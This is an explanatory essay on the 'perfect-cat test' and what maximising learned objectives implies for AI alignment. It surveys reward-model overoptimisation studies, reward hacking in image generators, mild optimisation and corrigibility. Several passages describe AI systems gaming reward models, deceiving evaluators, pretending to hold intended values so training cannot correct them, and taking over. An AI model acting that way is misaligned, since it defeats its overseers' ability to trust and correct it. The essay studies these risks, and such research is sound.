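Two panels of people would not end at exactly the same picture either, so the experimenter would need to run the human search with several separate panels and measure how far apart their winning pictures are. That distance is the noise ceiling. If a classifier's winning pictures are no further from the panels' pictures than those are from each other, the classifier has matched people as closely as the experiment can detect.

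## Running the same search on learned reward models

AI developers routinely search for outputs that get a high score from a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to score outputs such as answers or pictures. They use the scores to train a second model or to select among its outputs. Researchers have tracked how quality changes as the score rises, so this work is the closest measured counterpart of the perfect-cat test.

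### From comparisons to a score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question, or two pictures made for the same caption, and chooses the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns the scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability that people will choose A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 0.73. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the choices people made. As with a classifier's logits, adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

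The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the computer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The other common method is reinforcement learning. The computer repeatedly generates outputs, scores them, and changes the generating model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the training raises

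average of r − λ × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's outputs and the original's. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/λ), the same form of weighting that Zhou and colleagues applied to natural pictures. The penalty therefore works like an image prior, and a smaller λ lets the model move further.

Best-of-n sampling also moves away from the original model, by

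KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is about 1.8 for the best of 16 outputs and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

### A score that rises and then falls

The founding study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements at every stage of a search would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on most of those labels. They then searched for answers with high proxy scores and measured those answers' gold scores.

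The gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score was still rising. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. A gain of 0 means the answers are no better than the starting model's. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the slope is 1 − 0.2d, so the gain in gold score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to 0 at d = 10. The table compares this with a worse proxy, for which b = 0.25.

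| d | Samples needed (n) | Gold gain, b = 0.1 | Gold gain, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.16 | 60,000 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 24 million | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | about 10⁴⁴ | 0 | −15 |

Reaching the peak with the better proxy would take more samples than anyone could generate. With the worse proxy, the highest-scoring of 60,000 samples is a poorer answer than the highest-scoring of 150. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, so the lower rows of the table apply the formula well beyond the range they tested.

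The constants have different meanings in the reinforcement learning formula. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.4 when d = 2.7 and falls back to its starting value at d = 7.4. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so equal distances do not mean equally hard searches.

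Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, because b fell smoothly as their size increased. More data generally helped too, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. A larger answering model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early.

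Part of the gap between the two scores is expected. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a search for high proxy scores also selects for high noise, an effect Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings an average of half a point of gold score. Noise of this kind reduces the gain in gold score but cannot make the score fall.

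Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy rewards length and the search produces answers far longer than anyone wants. They did not think their models could manipulate the proxy on purpose, which would be adversarial Goodhart. These searches apparently reached some bad cases without an adversary, although the 2019 commenter had conjectured that only an adversary would be likely to run into them.

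The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4, another language model, judging the answers.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak rose linearly with √(log M). If it were proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in log M fitted almost equally well, but for the larger proxies the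 square root fitted better.

Their theory treats answer quality as a random draw from a bell curve. Comparisons give no information about answers that were never compared, so the search can do no better than pick the best answer that was. The highest of M draws rises roughly as √(2 log M), so even with perfect use of the comparisons, returns diminish steeply as more answers are compared.

### Attempts to move or remove the peak

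An obvious remedy is to use an ensemble of reward models, since an output that exploits one model's mistake may not get a high score from the others. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested two rules, one that took the lowest score in the ensemble and one that subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. With either rule, the gold score did not fall under best-of-n over the range tested. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to prevent a fall.

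Ensembles cannot remove mistakes that all their members share. Suppose each model's errors have a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, but adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reports shared errors of this kind. Models that differed from the start of training made better ensembles than models that differed only in the last stage, but searches still exploited errors common to the whole group. One reward model described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to give high scores to apologies. An ensemble would not help if every member had learned to do this from the same data.

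Developers can also collect new human judgements during the search and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the search into k stages, each with a new proxy, would raise the final gold score by b × d × log k, provided that a and b stayed the same and the distances covered in each stage could be added together. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning, four stages would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from zero to 5.1. These improvements were calculated, not measured. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the benefit of retraining shrinks with each round.

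Newer reward models can write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared these with reward models that answer immediately, using both kinds to train models that write short stories. The gold model learned from Reddit readers' votes on human-written stories, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79 percent of new pairs.

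The reasoning judges matched the gold model's choices on a fixed set of stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight comparisons, the story-writing model trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold rating. Models trained with reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and final ratings, an average of 130 Elo points compared with 60 for the others. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess. Training a judge for longer did not always help either. A reasoning judge with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent accuracy.

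These results do not show that reasoning itself does harm. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold model itself answers immediately. When Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare 80 pairs of stories, the side trained without reasoning won 42, close to an even split. The high gold ratings are also a doubtful guide to what readers would enjoy, since in one of the winning cases 94 percent of the stories opened with the same line.

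With a story-writing model of 4 billion weights, enlarging the immediate-answer judge from 4 to 14 billion weights raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. Among the reasoning judges, however, the one with 8 billion weights did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

### Image generators tuned on learned preferences

Image generators are a closer match to the cat search, because people can look at the pictures that the optimisation produces. Some developers tune the generator to raise an aesthetic score, which comes from a network trained to predict how people would rate a picture. Others use a preference score, which comes from a network trained on people's choices between pictures made for the same caption.

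In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), researchers traced the slope of the reward back through the generator and used it to adjust the generator's weights. After enough tuning on some rewards, the generator produced almost the same high-scoring picture every time. The researchers took this as a sign of defects in the reward. But *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that even with a perfect reward, a generator trained only to maximize its average score should always produce the highest-scoring picture.

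A search that keeps producing the same picture can therefore still pass the perfect-cat test, as long as the picture shows a cat. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes this loss of variety from "semantic collapse", in which people can no longer recognise the content. Of the two, only semantic collapse would be evidence that the reward model's concept of a cat differs from people's.

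In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), Kim, Jeong and colleagues studied how well four scores match people's judgements. They made 50 pictures for each of 550 captions and had three people label each picture as a good or bad match. For all four scores, the five highest-scoring pictures for a caption matched people's labels better than the top 25 did, so mild selection worked as intended. But when the researchers used one of the weaker scores to pick the best of 16, 64 and then 256 pictures, the chosen pictures got visibly worse. Heavy tuning on any of the four scores damaged both the pictures' quality and their match to the caption.

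Their remedy is similar to maximizing a class's probability instead of its logit. They scored each picture against its caption, such as "a photo of two dogs", and against similar captions, such as "a photo of three dogs", then passed all the scores through softmax. They also combined two reward models. When people compared pictures from the tuned generators, they chose this method's pictures as the better match to the caption about twice as often as pictures from generators tuned on the ordinary scores. With reinforcement learning, the method improved the match even more, but people rated the quality of the pictures lower.

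Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found that over-optimising a generator on a preference score produced vivid, over-saturated pictures, while over-optimising on an object detector's score produced simple scenes with the object in the middle. Every score they tried also led to malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining the preference score with the detector's score did not prevent this. The malformed objects resemble the cats with three faces and five eyes that a forum user remembered, although those cats came from a different kind of search.

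The reward models often failed to detect such faults. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as malformed and the other as sound. The preference score rated the sound picture higher in 53 percent of pairs, and the best of eight existing reward models did so in 68 percent. A new model built to detect malformed objects reached 80 percent, and adding its score to the training raised the pictures' realism scores on a separate benchmark. But generators tuned without the new model's score also beat the untuned generator on that benchmark's realism measure. Either tuning improved the pictures in other ways that outweighed the malformed objects, or the benchmark also failed to detect them.

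Bigger reward models seem to help here too. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with 1 to 26 billion weights at ByteDance. People checked whether the pictures contained what the captions described. One generator scored 74.1 before tuning, 74.9 after tuning with the smallest reward model and 84.8 after tuning with the largest. Training a reward model on written explanations raised the score from 81.6 to 83.6, but during tuning the reward model output its verdict before any explanation, so this does not test whether reasoning first would help.

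Wu and colleagues cite the variation in rewards late in training as evidence that their large reward models resist exploitation. This variation suggests that the generator had not settled on one type of picture, but varied pictures can still contain many malformed objects. Their human scores also come from finished generators, so they do not show whether quality had peaked earlier. The newer *DiT-Reward* (2026) used another reward model and still found over-optimisation. It also found that reward models trained on the same preferences pushed the generator towards different kinds of picture.

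### Comparison with the cat search

The cat search can set every pixel freely, whereas these searches start from a generator that already produces sensible answers or pictures. Best-of-n can only choose among the generator's outputs. Reinforcement learning can move further because it changes the generator's weights, but it still has the same starting point. A recognisable result is therefore partly due to the generator, as it is when an experimenter searches for a cat with a diffusion model.

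The searches also differ greatly in strength. The KL from uniformly random static to one exact 224 by 224 picture is the natural logarithm of the number of possible pictures, or about 835,000. For the best of 60,000 samples, it is 10. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, because a model can change in ways that affect neither score, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much damage to expect. But the gap does mean that the over-optimisation curves cover only the beginning of an unrestricted search.

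The language experiments also usually rely on a second model, rather than people, to judge whether quality has fallen. That model may make its own mistakes on outputs unlike its training data, so people might notice the decline earlier or later than the model's scores indicate. People did judge some of the tuned image generators, but only at chosen points in training, so those ratings do not show how human judgments changed over the whole of training either.

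The cat search could measure, with little effort, how people's judgments change as the classifier's score rises. An experimenter could save the picture each time the log-odds for "cat" rose by 5, continue until the score stopped rising, and show each saved picture to a different group of people, asking "What is this?" If the share who answered "cat" rose to 90 percent and then fell to 10, the final picture alone would suggest that the classifier had learned almost nothing about cats. The full curve would show that more people had seen a cat as the score rose, up to a certain score, and what that score was.

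## What each answer would imply for learned objectives

The 2019 commenter reasoned "by analogy" from a picture of a cat to the future of the world. The analogy relies on at least four premises.

1. An AI's learned objective is related to our values in the way a classifier's cat score is related to our concept of a cat.
2. The AI maximises that objective.
3. It searches through possible futures about as freely as gradient ascent searches through pixels.
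4. The objective stays fixed while the search gets stronger.

A learned objective is a quantity that a system acquired in training and that its choices, or a search run on it, push up. If all four premises are true, people's judgment of the cat image also applies to the future the AI would choose. If any premise is false, that future could be terrible even if the image looks like a cat to people, or good even if it doesn't.

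### When a small error matters

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the 2019 discussion about a year later and thought the participants had been arguing about different claims. He defines fragility as how much worse the outcome becomes for people if the goals of whoever is directing events change slightly, given a starting situation and an account of how events will unfold from it. Someone who expects one AI to take over quickly and maximise its goal will call value fragile, while someone who expects many AI systems, with people continually correcting them, may say it isn't. They could disagree about this even if they agreed exactly about how far the AI's values are from ours.

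Turner mentions a result that shows when a small error is harmless. Let u(s) be the true value of a state of the world s, let v(s) be the AI's learned version, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε in any state. If the AI picks the state a with the highest v, and b is the state that is really best, then

u(a) ≥ v(a) − ε ≥ v(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

The AI therefore loses at most 2ε, however hard it searches. Similarly, a classifier whose score stayed close to people's judgements on every possible picture would have to pass the perfect-cat test. Test accuracy can't show that a classifier stays this close, because it measures errors only on photographs.

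John Wentworth, another safety researcher, had argued in 2019 that nobody knows which measure of distance to use. Two futures that are close together in an AI's internal representation might be far apart in ours. He replied to Turner that we should ask under which measures of distance value is fragile, and sketched a toy model. Near the best state, true value falls off roughly as

u ≈ best value − ½(ax² + by²)

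where x and y are two ways the world can differ from the best state. Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 100. If the AI's favourite state is off by 1 in x, people lose 0.005, but if it is off by 1 in y, they lose 50. For a cat, x might be the shade of its fur and y the arrangement of its face. If something prevents the AI from changing y, its mistake about y does no harm. Wentworth said the model had a long list of problems, but it shows why the size of an error, on its own, doesn't tell us how much damage it will do.

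### Concepts and values

Rohin Shah, also a safety researcher, replied to Wentworth in 2019 that machine learning seems very good at learning measures of distance. He argued that simple hand-written rules for recognising images or speech would be fragile, but learned ones work. He attributed adversarial examples to limited data, from which a network learns concepts that predict labels but don't match the things people care about. He thought a system would learn concepts much like ours if it trained on images from many more conditions, as well as touch and perhaps sound, and could act on the world and observe the results.

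Wentworth objected that a network could become very good at predicting hidden parts of a picture and still group things in ways no person would. But when Shah narrowed the claim to trees, Wentworth agreed that a vision model with rich enough training data would probably have a concept of a tree that people accept. So both seem to have expected a good classifier to share our ordinary visual concepts, though neither said what its highest-scoring picture would look like. They disagreed about whether this would also hold for values, and Wentworth gave three reasons to doubt it.

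- Trees are clusters of similar arrangements of atoms, so a system that predicts the world has good reason to learn about them. It could in principle predict the world without treating anything in it as having values.
- Values depend partly on what people would choose in situations that never arise.
- People mostly agree on what a tree is, but they disagree about what is good and even about what values are.

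The first reason seems weaker for AI systems that learn from human writing. People write constantly about what they want and what they think is wrong, so a system needs some grasp of values to predict the text. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, contrasts this with evolution. Natural selection could not make early humans want to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Current AI systems acquire concepts such as honesty early in training, before developers begin to shape their behaviour. Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined the AI developer Anthropic, thinks this makes it more likely that human concepts will shape the systems' motivations.

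The forum post *Natural Categories Update* describes an extreme form of the optimistic view, in which a trained network contains any concept that a few words or pictures can convey to a person who already knows it, and we can find that concept in the network. The post's main evidence is textual inversion, a technique that uses a few example pictures to find the point in an image generator's internal space that stands for a particular object or style. The post concedes that Goodhart problems would remain even then. It might become easy to tell an AI to make paperclips, but not to tell it to avoid doing anything stupid along the way.

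One reply to the post noted that training on human data pushes a network to divide up the world as people do, much more than learning by playing against itself would. Another reply pointed out that it is hard to make an AI's goal refer to an object in the world rather than to a picture of it. A cat classifier can't help with this problem, since it only receives pictures. A robot that maximised such a classifier's score could succeed by holding a photograph of a cat in front of its camera.

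A system can also learn a concept without having it as a goal. A trained classifier only scores pictures, and in the perfect-cat test the experimenter searches for pictures with a high cat score. In an AI that makes plans, training determines what the search aims for, and this might have little to do with the system's concept of good. Such an AI could understand human values as thoroughly as it understands chemistry and use both only to predict what will happen. A pass would therefore be evidence about which concepts networks learn, but would tell us little about their goals.

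People argued about this long before 2019. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed training machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then giving more intelligent machines the goal of producing whatever the first machines had learned to recognise. Yudkowsky replied that the more intelligent machines would fill every place they could reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. In 2006 Hibbard answered that a machine better than people at recognising happiness would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. He was predicting that such a machine would pass the perfect-cat test with "happy person" in place of "cat".

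Participants in the 2022 discussion still disagreed about what Yudkowsky had meant. He wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of a category such as "good", which no set of examples could fully settle. If that is the problem, a classifier's highest-scoring picture is relevant because it shows what one learned category favors at its extreme. But by 2013, people in his circle usually described the worry as a capable AI that would know what we value and not care, and a highest-scoring picture that looked exactly like a cat would not address that worry.

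### Whether the AI maximises

Many AI systems, such as language models that imitate human writing and generators that draw typical faces, sample from a distribution rather than search for the highest value of anything. How such a system would behave at the extreme of some score matters little if nobody searches for that extreme.

Turner thinks developers should avoid designs that search for whatever scores highest. He describes a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If we want diamonds, we train the grader to predict how many diamonds each plan would produce and the actor to find the plan with the highest grade. According to Turner, the resulting system pursues high grades rather than diamonds. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. Ten choices at each of 100 steps give 10¹⁰⁰ plans, and the grader will badly overrate some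 of them.

Turner doesn't think better graders can solve this. He imagines replacing the grader with a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about each plan. He argues that some sequence of commands would still impair their thinking enough that they would stop early and write down an enormous number.

Turner illustrates his alternative with a story about two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. The first child looks for the plan that would get the highest rating from his mental model of his mother. The second child cares about working hard and behaving well. The first child gains if he finds a plan that his model overrates, but the second has no reason to look for one. Turner says that he considers at most three plans in most of his own planning, and that most of the work is deciding what to think about next. On this view, gradient ascent on a cat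 score is like the first child's search, and its strange results come from a kind of search that a sensible agent would avoid.

Other researchers were not convinced. One replied that searching for high-scoring plans may be a good way to act intelligently, in which case someone will build systems that do it and others will have to make them safe. Wei Dai, a long-time participant in these debates, expected a system that maximises to outperform an equally capable one that doesn't. Turner expected the opposite, because a maximiser must spend effort protecting its judgement from its own search. Dai also pointed out that people search only a little and still talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies. Turner accepted this as some evidence that harmful ideas are common enough for a limited search to find them.

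Turner's design also leaves open what happens if the second child comes to care about the wrong thing. A child with a slightly wrong idea of good behaviour won't try to fool himself, but he will act on that idea.

A participant in another forum discussion described an agent with one network that predicts the world, one that suggests actions and one that scores the results. A planner combines them and chooses the plan with the best score, so it finds the scoring network's mistakes without an outside adversary. This weakens the 2019 commenter's distinction between extremal and adversarial Goodhart, because ordinary planning selects for the same mistakes an attacker would look for.

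An opponent replied that an agent rewarded for producing diamonds would learn to study geology, and would have no particular reason to look for fake diamonds that its own scoring network mistakes for real ones. The first participant answered that training would correct only the mistakes that appeared during it, and that a new environment would bring others. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

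### Limiting the search

Some designs optimise less hard on purpose, which researchers call mild optimisation. The best-known example is the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a competent person might suggest, then picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the top 1 percent, so no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm we measure as zero or more,

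expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that wrongly gets the highest score. A full maximiser chooses it every time, but a 1 percent quantilizer chooses it once in 10,000 decisions. The same limit applies to the best-of-n sampling in the reward-model experiments, since keeping the best of 100 samples can't make any outcome more than 100 times as likely.

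The same limit applies to good plans. If only one plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer will choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions. Lowering q can make the cure more likely, but it weakens the guarantee against disaster in the same proportion. At q = one in a million, the quantilizer might choose the disaster every time. An AI that only needs to match a good human plan can use a fairly large q, but one that has to do far better than any example needs strong optimisation, which brings back the risk that mild optimisation was meant to avoid.

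### How free the search is

The pixel search has unusually few constraints, since it can give any pixel any colour without penalty. In the world, physics, money and other people limit what an AI can bring about. Many high-scoring arrangements of matter may be impossible to reach, so an AI's search might never find the equivalent of colourful static. In this respect, the results of unconstrained pixel searches could make learned objectives look more dangerous than they are.

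But an AI's plan can influence the judge, for example by deceiving whoever evaluates the result. This can't happen in the cat search, because gradient ascent has no way to alter the classifier's weights and people see the picture only after the search has ended. In 2022 one participant imagined replacing the learned score with perfect human labellers and argued that the outcome would still be bad, because the AI might find it easier to fake a result that the labellers would approve of than to do what they had asked.

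Developers could also keep the search near familiar plans, much as an image prior keeps it near natural pictures. The defender of image generators suggested this in 2022. The opponent answered that most good futures would look strange to us now, so a planner that stays close to what people have done could not reach them. The defender thought retraining the planner on its own imagined futures would gradually extend what it could plan, and noted that people can plan for strange futures too.

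Such a prior could steer a planner away from valuable new medical treatments. A planner in 1750 that had learned only from past treatments would have considered giving people cowpox to prevent smallpox extremely unlikely, along with thousands of other untried treatments. Most of those would have been useless or harmful, but vaccination saved a vast number of lives, and a penalty for unfamiliar plans would have counted against all of them alike. How much this matters depends on the task. An AI that books train tickets loses almost nothing by staying with familiar plans, but one that looks for new medicines could miss the treatments we most want.

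### An objective that stays fixed

Shah accepted part of the pessimistic argument. He thought that freezing an AI's learned picture of human values and then greatly increasing its abilities was reasonably likely to end badly, though he wasn't sure. But he expected the AI to keep learning, and its picture of our values to improve along with its abilities.

Another participant predicted, without having tried it, that a GAN would produce strange, inhuman faces if its discriminator stopped learning while its generator continued. An AI with one part that acts and another that judges could go wrong in the same way once people stop labelling its results. Continued correction may not prevent this either, since Nguyen and colleagues found that fifteen successive digit networks all remained easy to fool.

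Correction also works only if the AI lets people correct it. Grace mentioned the possibility of an AI that only pretended to have the intended values. It would keep earning reward for good behaviour, so more training might never correct its real goal. The perfect-cat test can't detect this problem, because a classifier has no information about whether it is being tested.

Joe Carlsmith adds in a talk that developers should avoid changing an AI and its circumstances at the same time. If we knew a simulated human brain well and wanted to give it a high-stakes job, we would not also give it an untested drug to raise its intelligence on the first day. Similarly, he would like developers to test a system at a fixed level of ability, and then give it more freedom without making it more capable in the same step. This would keep the objective and the strength of the search fixed while people learned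 how the AI behaved, though the new situations could still bring surprises.

Wentworth's more basic objection to Shah's optimism was that nobody could check it. He considered a safety method useless if people could neither guarantee beforehand that it would work nor confirm afterwards that it had. He said an engineer designing the world's largest bridge would run simulations of the new design rather than rely on most earlier bridges having stood, because extrapolating from smaller ones leaves too much uncertainty.

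Shah replied that he was predicting what would happen, and that such predictions help people decide which problems to work on even without a guarantee. Another participant asked why verification should matter if the world turned out fine. Both points are reasonable, but although a 70 percent chance that a method will work is enough to choose a research topic, switching on a system that could take over the world requires far more confidence.

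### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares made a related argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, current training methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. The world such a system most wants would be almost worthless to people. A superintelligent system would be able to take over and create that world, so building one by current methods would lead to that outcome.

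Like the perfect-cat test, this argument concerns a maximum, since the world an AI "most wants" is the one it scores highest. Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force would create a nearly worthless world. But he denies that we need to build AI systems with goals we would trust at that extreme. He would rather build systems that follow instructions, refuse to seize power, and don't resist being shut down. People in the field often call such systems corrigible.

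Carlsmith compares two tasks. In one, an AI looks at several pictures and chooses one that contains a cat. In the other, it looks at several possible actions and chooses one that fits a common-sense reading of its instructions. Neither task requires the most cat-like picture or the most obedient action, so a classifier could fail the perfect-cat test and still do the first task well. He makes the same point with an AI that avoids "schmonesty" violations, where schmonesty is a concept slightly different from honesty. Such an AI might still refuse to lie in every case that matters for safety.

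At the talk, an audience member asked whether this comparison would still hold under more powerful search. Carlsmith granted that searching for an image classifier's "maximally cat picture" would produce something weird, but said that if you ask ChatGPT for one, you get an ordinary cat. That is weak evidence about learned scores, because an image generator draws a picture that fits the request and doesn't search for the image that a classifier scores highest.

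His better answer was that refusing an action is different from maximising a quantity. An honest person refuses to tell a lie now even if they will tell five lies later as a result, so they are not trying to minimise the number of lies. A system that refuses forbidden actions in this way only has to classify each action it considers.

However, search comes back if the system also pursues a long-term goal. Suppose an AI wants to make money and refuses any plan that it classifies as a lie. It will look for the most profitable plan that isn't classified as a lie, including misleading plans that have been misclassified. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, and Carlsmith considers it one of the main difficulties for his approach. The classifier's boundary then needs to be in the right place for plans that a search has selected. Work by Reznik and colleagues addresses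 this more closely than the perfect-cat test does, and it found that robust classifiers' boundaries often differ from people's.

Carlsmith points out that nobody has produced an argument for the fragility of corrigibility comparable to the old argument for the fragility of value. That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers disaster directly from an AI's strangeness, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is robust. Carlsmith himself says that relying on strange, smarter-than-human systems to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, and that they would need to be far more reliable than an image classifier.

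### What follows from each result

Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. People could easily make the same mistake with the cat test. Anyone who would take a monstrous image as a warning should decide before the test how much an image that looks like a cat would reassure them.

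| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary classifier fails | High accuracy on photographs doesn't ensure a sensible maximum | The classifier knows nothing about cats, or every AI with learned goals is dangerous |
| A robust classifier passes | A different training method can make a free search end at a recognisable cat | The same method would work for values, or every other maximum is also good |
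| A classifier passes only with a strong prior | The score and the prior together can produce a cat | The score would be safe to maximise without the prior |
| Classifiers pass for cats but fail for abstract categories | Success with visible objects is poor evidence about values | No classifier could learn abstract categories |

A single failure by an ordinary classifier would refute the claim that any concept learned well enough to score highly on test data is safe to maximise. It would not refute most other optimistic views. Shah could still say that the classifier needed richer data, Turner could say that nobody should maximise a grader's score, and Carlsmith could say that we only need AI systems to choose acceptable actions. A pessimist would still have to defend the other three premises to predict disaster from the failure.

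A pass can't refute the opposite claim so easily, because a classifier may have many maxima and each search finds only one. Suppose 300 searches from random starting points all end in pictures that people call cats. If one search in 100 failed to end in such a picture, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. We could therefore be fairly confident that this kind of search fails less than 1 percent of the time. But a stronger search might find an unrecognisable picture that scores higher than all 300 cats, and a true maximiser would choose that picture. The low failure rate is reassuring only if the AI's search resembles the one we tested.

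If a robust classifier passed the test, that result would also be hard to repeat for values, because robust training assumes that tiny changes to an image's pixels don't change what it shows. We have no similar rule for which changes to a plan are harmless. Moving a decimal point in a prescription can kill the patient, while translating the whole prescription may change nothing that matters. To apply the method to plans, we would first need to know which small changes people care about, and that is much of what the AI was supposed to learn.

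If classifiers passed only with a strong prior, the result would favour designs that restrict the search, such as quantilizers or penalties for unfamiliar plans. We would then want to know how far the AI can move from familiar plans before the results turn bad, and whether the outcomes we want lie within that range. An experimenter could measure the equivalent range for cat images by weakening the prior step by step. That measurement would not tell us the range for plans, since nobody has a model of good futures as reliable as current models of natural images.

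The last row of the table would be the most informative about the disagreement between Wentworth and Shah. An experimenter could run the same search for categories such as "happy person", "safe kitchen" and "fair trial", and ask people to describe what they see. If the "happy person" image is a face with an enormous grin, people might say that the classifier has learned to recognise smiles. People agree less about these categories than about cats, so the experimenter would have to measure that disagreement first. If people recognised the cats but not the more abstract categories, that would support Wentworth's view that success at learning the concept of a tree is weak evidence of success at learning values. If they recognised both, his view would look weaker, though we still wouldn't know whether an AI with those concepts would act on them.

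Wentworth expected that a reliable method for verifying that a person and a network share a concept would carry over from images to values, even if the shared concepts themselves did not. This gives even sceptics a reason to run the experiment on cats, which are good for developing such a method because people can see at a glance when it has given the wrong answer.
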